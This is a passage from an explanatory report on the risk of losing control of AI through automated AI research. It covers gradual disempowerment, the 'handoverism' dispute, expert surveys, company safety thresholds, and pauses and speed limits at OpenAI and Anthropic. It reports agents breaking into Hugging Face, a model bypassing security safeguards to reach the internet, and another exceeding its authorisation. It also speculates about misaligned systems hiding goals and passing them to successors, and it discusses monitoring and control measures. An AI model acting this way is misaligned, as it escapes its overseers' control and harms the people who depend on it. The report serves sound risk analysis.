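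For over a century, about 60% of GDP in the United States has gone to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies pay workers, who spend their wages on what they want, so companies have a reason to produce it. If AI does most of the work, workers receive much less of that money. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would also lose business to faster rivals.

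People might not notice their loss of influence at first. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 12%. Workers would earn twice as much in total, but their share of economic influence would be a fifth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities, because AI systems made more profitable use of land, energy and raw materials. Wages might be a misleading warning sign, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise as automation spreads and then collapse before automation is complete.

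Governments also need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders, and some may refuse. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and relied on AI for policing would have less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. They apply similar reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but one that AI systems passed on to each other could survive without human followers.

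Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, using one institution to correct another, could backfire. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. By the time people wanted to reverse the process, they might have lost the leverage that strikes, protests and tax payments once gave them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

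Each step is believable, but the evidence consists mostly of analogies, since no economy has ever run without human labour. The analogy with oil is inconclusive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is fair, because people would keep much of their leverage if progress stalled while important work still needed them. But these scenarios don't require fast progress, and automated research makes a stall less likely.

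### The dispute over "handoverism"

In November 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about handing over power to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes "handoverism" as planning to let AI systems take charge. On 25 November, Axios reported that this was a common view at Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios' sources described a consensus among some employees associated with Dario Amodei that people will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it.

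Amodei called the claim absurd in a reply that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He compared government by AI to autocracy, and said he would not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency even if either made better decisions than democracy, which he doubts autocracy does. He treated having AI do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, as a separate question, on which his views are mixed. He thinks AI building its successors may need limits, and says it would not be safe for Claude to do this without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

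Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios' follow-up, cites people familiar with discussions at the company who say the belief is common there. It also mentions an old Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Their account and Amodei's could both be accurate, because some employees may disagree with him, and expecting a handover is different from wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the idea a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, but added that those who hold it don't always think it is good. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, finds Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements.

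Rival executives have also spoken out against a handover. Sam Altman said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future", and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said society should not accept one. Amodei accused some of his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate as much as Anthropic's.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks may be hard to maintain. In the gradual scenario, nobody decides to let AI govern. Each decision to automate a task can be sensible, but together these decisions may leave elected officials with formal authority and no practical way to use it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described the pressure to automate in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that embracing AI has been the best predictor of success for any organisation in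 recent decades.

Mowshowitz thinks none of the other companies has a workable plan for building superintelligence while keeping people in charge either, and the only better alternative he knows of is not to build it. Boaz Barak proposes using AI to monitor AI, so that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones, but he doesn't think the present path will achieve this. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such systems at all. Amodei's reply is about who should govern powerful AI once it exists, so it doesn't answer this objection.

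### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumptions behind both routes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades while people and organisations remain in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. Their argument does not depend on AI progress stalling, so faster progress at Anthropic does not refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn that readers who accepted their argument because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it.

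Narayanan and Kapoor's most important point is that capability is different from power. A system without money, passwords or machinery cannot do much, however capable it is. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will become more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, through the institutions and rules that determine how much power a capable system gets.

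This is a good reason not to assume that every jump in test scores makes systems more dangerous. But capable systems can sometimes take power that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did when they got onto the internet. Automated research also requires a company to deliberately give its systems some power, because an AI researcher that could not change training code or run experiments would be of little use.

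Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that adoption is slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes three stages, which are inventing a method, developing products and getting them adopted, and points to a big gap between models and products. A hospital, for example, has to reorganise its work and satisfy regulators before a better model changes much. dkalish replies that profit and the race between the United States and China will shorten these delays.

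How quickly hospitals adopt AI hardly matters at first for the sudden route. The early stages of *AI 2027* take place inside one company, which can use its own models as soon as they work. Slow adoption would delay the later stages, when AI systems need influence over governments and factories. It would also lengthen the gradual route and give people more time to respond, though Kulveit and colleagues never claimed that this route would be quick.

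Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the argument about safety does not depend on slow adoption. They would rather strengthen defences throughout society than try to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, which relies on a single chokepoint. Defenders have AI too, so a bank could use it to find and repair weaknesses in its software before an attacker found them.

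The argument that defenders will have AI too is a strong reply to worries about criminals with AI, or about one escaped system in a world full of others. It is weaker if the attacker is the most capable model in existence and only its developer has access to it. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's defender, Agent-3, is a generation behind the system it supervises. Defenders would need AI that was nearly as capable as the attacker and did not share its faults.

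Narayanan and Kapoor add that control can take many forms. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they consider alignment research misconceived and compare it to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things." They would treat AI safety like cybersecurity, as a continuous process of finding and fixing weaknesses. The options between perfect alignment and a person approving every action include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, and giving each program only the access it needs. Some of these could contain a misaligned system without correcting its goals. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts with such a measure, restricting Agent-4's shared memory.

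Cybersecurity is an imperfect comparison because companies learn about it largely from breaches, and they recover from most of them. If a misaligned system secretly passed its goals to a more capable successor, the company might not find out in time to recover. Prospect's *It's just weird* (2025) also argues that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet, which makes it harder to know where to put a circuit breaker. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also thinks AI may be very different from normal technology, and considers both governance and technical progress on alignment urgent. These are reasons to add alignment research to the other forms of control, which are still needed because they could work even when alignment fails.

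### Chips, power and factories

AI systems also depend on people to make their chips, generate their electricity and repair their data centres. Even in *AI 2027*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips in August 2027, and officials agree to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Robots cannot yet operate the whole supply chain, so an AI system that killed the people it depends on would soon stop running. This makes sudden human extinction within the next few years hard to believe.

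AI's physical dependence on people is a weaker reason to expect them to stay in control. A misaligned system could wait until robots had taken over the economy, as the systems in the story do. In the meantime it could make itself useful, and the engineers at a power station would keep supplying electricity to a company that paid its bills. This dependence gives people a way to stop AI, but they have to realise that something is wrong and agree to act.

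### When the systems are already in place

Some of these objections assume that AI systems do not yet have much responsibility. If companies and governments already used them widely, the objection that adoption will be slow would fail. The objection that capability is not the same as power would also be weak, since the systems would already have accounts, passwords and authority over decisions. People could still take these away, but they would be giving up systems they relied on rather than declining to adopt new ones.

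The argument that defenders would also have AI holds only if they can choose between independent systems. If a ministry and its auditor used the same company's model, one fault could affect both the work and the check on it. Limits on access would still help if organisations set them before coming to depend on the systems. Adding limits later would be harder, because much of an organisation's work might already rely on the access it wanted to remove.

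People could still cut the power, but doing so would become more disruptive every year. Suppose a government agency used AI to pay pensions and had laid off the staff who had done it. Shutting the system down would stop the payments until the agency had hired and trained replacements, and an official would have to order this on a suspicion that might be wrong. An agency that had kept a manual backup could switch off the system for a week while it investigated. Gradually coming to depend on AI can therefore make a sudden loss of control more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control to include cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly, and a government could reach that point while the off switch still worked.

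## What researchers think the odds are, and why they differ

Nobody has a well-founded estimate of the chance that automated research will end in a permanent loss of control. Researchers have estimated the odds of related events, such as an intelligence explosion or human extinction caused by AI of any kind, and these estimates are easy to confuse with one another.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

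In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked directly about automated research. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at a leading AI company, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

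Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify all the other risks by speeding everything up. They did not necessarily think it was likely, though. Sixteen researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, including at least 11 of the 20 who had named the risk. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

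Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. University researchers more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas would overcome, and most of the researchers who had little concern about the risk were academics. One PhD student doubted that current models could come up with field-changing ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will change a field. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies remembered the objections of earlier years, which had "just turned out to be false".

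Exceptions on both sides included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student and a company researcher who expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

The split between companies and universities is plausible but rests on a small and unusual sample. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. A single author developed the categories for the analysis, and Claude sorted the interviews for the charts comparing the groups. The interviews ended just before the period in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, so some doubters may have changed their minds since.

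### What larger surveys asked

A total of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues took part in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* in October 2023. One question described the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it was unlikely to be.

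Other respondents answered a question that assumed AI would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty years. So the typical respondent expected a dramatic speedup eventually but doubted that it would be sudden. The timing matters for human supervision because new institutions could be built in thirty years but not in two.

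The wording of a question can change the answer substantially. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5%. When it asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

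AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which suggests that opinion shifted less than the doubled median implies. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

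Even this latest round is dated, because its respondents answered before Anthropic released Claude Code. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Only 10% of the people invited responded. In 2023, when 15% did, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely than others to take part, but their answers about extremely bad outcomes were about the same as everyone else's. This suggests that having fewer senior researchers didn't skew those answers much, but worried people may still have been more likely to respond.

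The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, while 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. Many of them may have been picturing different things. The poll defined such AI as a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement, and people can reasonably disagree about how much involvement counts as little.

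In the same poll, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Only 8% said it was not at all plausible. These answers show that the worry is common, but they cannot be converted into odds, since a person might call a 5% chance plausible.

### The joint paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and 18 others published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Those who work at companies signed in a personal capacity, according to a report on the Greek technology site InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The paper is evidence of what some company insiders and prominent academics can agree on.

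Chan and colleagues claim that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They say preliminary evidence suggests that this could trigger an intelligence explosion, which would severely increase the risk of losing control. They give no probability for either event.

The first of three rough extrapolations uses METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. This length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could complete research projects that would take a human expert several months.

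The second concerns the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do up to a day's worth of AI research. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's models. A workforce that size would also take all the computing power OpenAI uses to serve its customers, so a real company would have a smaller but still enormous one.

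The third estimates how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns to research, r, in three areas of AI, and their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. With the model's two exponents at their average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

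That date is quite sensitive to r. With β unchanged, the lowest central estimate of r would put the tenfold speed-up at about two and a half years, and the highest would put it at about nine months. If r were below 1, the speed-up would never come, and for two of the three areas the 90% range of plausible values extends below 1. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the extra chips, in which case r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips.

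Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on computing power is mixed, and that they lack data on which tasks will resist automation and direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They also accept that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. They argue for acting now because the stakes are high and it would be difficult to prepare once an intelligence explosion had begun. That argument would hold even if an explosion were less likely than not.

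A month later, Karthik Tadepalli did estimate part of this. In simulations for *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, software progress sustained its own acceleration in 49% of cases, close to the estimate of about 50% by Davidson and colleagues. Neither figure includes the chance that people then lose control. Uncertainty about how fast AI is becoming more efficient accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result.

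### Individual estimates and changes of mind

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, has said he personally sees a greater than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. This is much more pessimistic than the similar-looking median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey, because the survey question had no deadline and also counted a permanent loss of power that humanity survives. Hubinger's figure is not specifically about automated research either.

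Paul Christiano, an influential AI safety researcher, gave no number but described an event closer to this report's subject. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). This was a change from his long-held view that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe.

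In November, METR's report on Anthropic led more people, including Ryan Greenblatt and Tadepalli, to expect faster progress. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's organisation, moved in the same direction in a November update cited by Pistillo and colleagues, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. But the new evidence was about the pace of research, and was little help in judging whether the resulting systems would be misaligned or able to take power.

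### Where the sceptics get off

Sceptics of the scenario often accept a good part of the argument, and they reject it at different points.

| Sceptic | Step in doubt | What they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) | AI does the research: agents failed at open-ended projects | Agents can do all the engineering |
| Nathan Lambert (March 2026) | Progress keeps accelerating: friction will hold it closer to a straight line | AI is already central to building its successors |
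| Naam (September 2026) | Progress keeps accelerating: the feedback is far too weak | AI will at some point improve itself autonomously |
| Klainerman (October 2026) | Progress keeps accelerating: nobody has demonstrated it for general intelligence | Some systems can already improve their own ability to make further changes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | AI takes lasting power: people decide how much power it gets | AI will transform society over decades |

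Sayash Kapoor appears twice because he has two separate reasons for doubt, and only the first would disappear if agents learned to do open-ended research next year. None of these positions depends on AI systems being well aligned, so a person could think misalignment quite likely and still consider a lasting loss of control improbable.

### How moderate differences multiply

Two people who disagree only moderately about each step can reach very different conclusions about the whole argument. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a survey. Each is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier steps have happened.

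| Step | More sceptical reader | More worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do most AI research | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Progress speeds up and keeps speeding up | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Human supervision falls behind | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Misalignment goes unnoticed or is passed on | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| AI systems gain power that people cannot take back | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All five | 2.4% | about 22% |

The two readers' probabilities differ by at most 0.3 on any single step, but the worried reader's total is about nine times the sceptical reader's. Most of the gap comes from the last three steps, which have the least evidence. If METR's report persuaded the sceptical reader to adopt the worried reader's numbers for the first two steps, the sceptical reader's total would rise only from 2.4% to about 4.6%. Someone can therefore accept that AI research is speeding up sharply and still have good reason to think a catastrophe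 is unlikely.

An important objection is that the steps are correlated. Multiplying their probabilities gives the right answer if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, but people are tempted to judge each step separately. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one where each of five steps has a 90% chance of happening or one where each has a 10% chance. Someone who judged the steps separately would give each a 50% chance and arrive at a total of 3%. The true chance that all five happen is about 30%, because they all happen 59% of the time in the first world and almost never in the second.

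Correlation between the steps can also lower the total. AI systems that can do most AI research might also be good at detecting misalignment, in which case the first step would make the fourth less likely.

The total also leaves out other ways of losing control, such as a gradual handover of decisions. If those added an independent 5% chance, the sceptical reader's overall figure would be about 7% instead of 2.4%, and most of that risk would come from routes other than automated research. Estimates like Hubinger's are not limited to one route, so they should be higher than any product of these five steps.

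### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People at AI companies have seen the newest systems at work, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they also have reasons besides the evidence to believe that those systems will become very powerful. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors. Claiming that AI will soon do its own research can help a company do that, even if the claim is also meant as a warning.

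The joint paper is harder to explain as salesmanship, because it proposes that governments consider mandatory reporting and limits on how fast capabilities may grow, which would restrict the companies that employ some of its authors. But regulation can favour some companies over others, and Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every developer except the one it prefers.

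University researchers have less money at stake in AI companies' success, but academia rewards doubt. One interviewee said that an academic who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics could lose their funding over the subject. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people take a lack of criticism as a lack of knowledge. Critics can also become known for their doubts and find it awkward to abandon them, while safety researchers may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

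None of this shows who is right, but it is a reason to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check than to anyone's overall estimate of the odds. Such evidence may soon become scarcer. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

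## How AI companies have responded

AI companies included this scenario in their safety policies well before anyone could say how likely it was. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability or research speed-up at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls such promises "if-then commitments". He compares them to a minimum viable product, an early version released to find its flaws. He expects them to be vague and thinly justified at first, and thinks critics should ask how often companies revise them and whether they eventually settle the open questions.

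Companies can also revise a policy to remove a promise before the promise takes effect. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company changed this approach in October 2024 and released its first level-three model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. By then the policy described the fourth level only in general terms, without the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised.

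### Three companies' thresholds

The table compares the thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Either company may have changed its thresholds since.

| Company and level | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI helps to double the pace of progress | Closer monitoring of AI development, security research, and systematic tests of alignment |
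| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security |
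| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Stronger security still |

All three companies have one test for AI that replaces researchers and another for the pace of progress. Of their thresholds, only OpenAI's "Critical" level calls for a halt, but reaching it requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. A company that had doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, would still be far below that level. Google DeepMind does not say how much faster counts as "substantially", which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has crossed its threshold.

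Anthropic defines its threshold in the most detail. It requires the pace of progress to double, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this means making two years' worth of progress in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that doubled its pace by hiring more people would not meet the threshold. The trend must also seem likely to speed up progress further if it continues.

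### Anthropic's evidence in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but said the report did not adequately support it. METR considered the staff survey weak, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered the danger of full automation but overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before that point. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any important field.

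By August 2026 Anthropic could no longer rely much on tests of individual tasks, because its newest models had reached the top of the scale. A security blogger writes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) that the company's second report rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Anthropic said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2".

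METR reviewed that claim in November with access to the unredacted report. It agreed that the risk was low, but thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. The public statement of "less than 2" was therefore accurate, but it didn't show how close the company was to its threshold, since it could equally have meant 1.3. According to Zinner, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

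### How the company met a threshold that its model did not

Anthropic then changed its position in the prospectus for its share sale. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

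A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. In it, the company said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model was not close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

Anthropic could reasonably say that none of its models had met the threshold but that its research programme had, because the policy lets the company meet the threshold by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one. Suppose the pace of progress rises steadily over a year from 1.4 to 2.2 times the old pace. The average for that year is 1.8, so the newest model shows no doubling. If the pace keeps rising at the same rate, the average for the following year will be 2.6, which is more than double the old pace.

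Allowing for expectations makes the policy more useful. A model's test scores reflect finished research, so a company that waited for them would introduce its safeguards late. But expectations are harder to check. Zinner points out that the prospectus does not say which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and that the company had removed its forecasts from METR's public report.

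The evidence is ambiguous partly because the policy uses two baselines. Anthropic has to compare its current pace with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and with the pace it would expect today without AI's help. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's pace is about twice the first baseline but only about 1.7 times the second. Someone who gave more weight to the first comparison could think the company had crossed the threshold, as METR's Ajeya Cotra did, while someone who required both could disagree.

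Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and more thorough alignment tests. It separates these plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

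### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI was the first company to slow down. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and monitor more of its agents' work. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

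A broader pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* attributes this to an incident in which an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. That month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

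These measures affect different parts of the risk. Pausing training delays the next model, and pausing testing and internal use stops the current one from causing harm. Shelving a release protects the public from a model's mistakes and from misuse, but it does not slow automated research, because the company can still use the model on its own work.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In June, Anthropic began arguing for a collective slowdown. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes the company's proposal for a mechanism for developers to slow down or pause together if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. Anthropic pointed to nuclear arms control as a loose model but gave few details.

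In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry had to slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation for that forecast in the essay's opening argument, and it is much more specific than anything the investigation of the attack established.

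He is more persuasive on what a slowdown would achieve. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn from their failures. Today's models can, so an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of ability would give researchers time to study those failures.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, as some banks do with regulators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* says this included giving the evaluators desks, badges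 and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out five principles for legislation and described the voluntary measures Anthropic was already taking. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The table combines his proposals with these measures, as described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and in an article hostile to Amodei on Freedom Bunker (2026).

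| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training, internal use and release, and disclosure of serious incidents | Assesses risks before more powerful training runs |
| Testing and audits | Tests by a government body or licensed outsiders, with power for the authorities to block a model | Holds back new frontier releases until it can detect misuse better |
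| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors | Is trying a wait of 14 days |
| Safety standards that rise with capability | Power for the authorities to stop training or deployment if a company falls short | Has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

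Anthropic's speed limit addresses the feedback loop most directly. After the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model to make future ones more capable. During the wait, staff can still use the model for safety and security research once they have checked that it is safe to use internally. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

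The table shows the greatest number of model generations that could follow one another in a year if each model had to finish training and then wait before helping to build the next. It assumes that the next training run starts as soon as the wait ends.

| Time to train a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

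A mandatory 14-day wait makes only a modest difference when training runs take about three months. The wait would matter much more if training became very fast, because each round would still take at least 14 days.

The wait is also supposed to give people time to study a new model. Fourteen days looks short, since METR took 11 weeks to examine Anthropic's research. Eleven weeks falls within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

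A speed limit would be hard to enforce. A company could make many small improvements to a model and claim that none of them advanced the frontier. It could also describe research that makes models more capable as safety work, and the two often overlap. Outside evaluators would have a better chance of noticing either practice than a regulator who only read the company's reports.

### The six-week delay

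Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. More than 100 others are to follow. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

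How much a company sacrifices by delaying six weeks depends on its lead. Amodei calls the sacrifice very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would give up half its lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, since some research continues on a reduced scale. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* describes a footnote in which Amodei says this work will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

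Critics accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. The October prospectus had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month and given protection against theft as the reason, so Anthropic did not invent the security explanation for the November essay. But this also means the delay was not a new concession when Amodei announced it.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

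Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one of their own. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which the industry would raise as safeguards and human abilities improved. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

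OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then:

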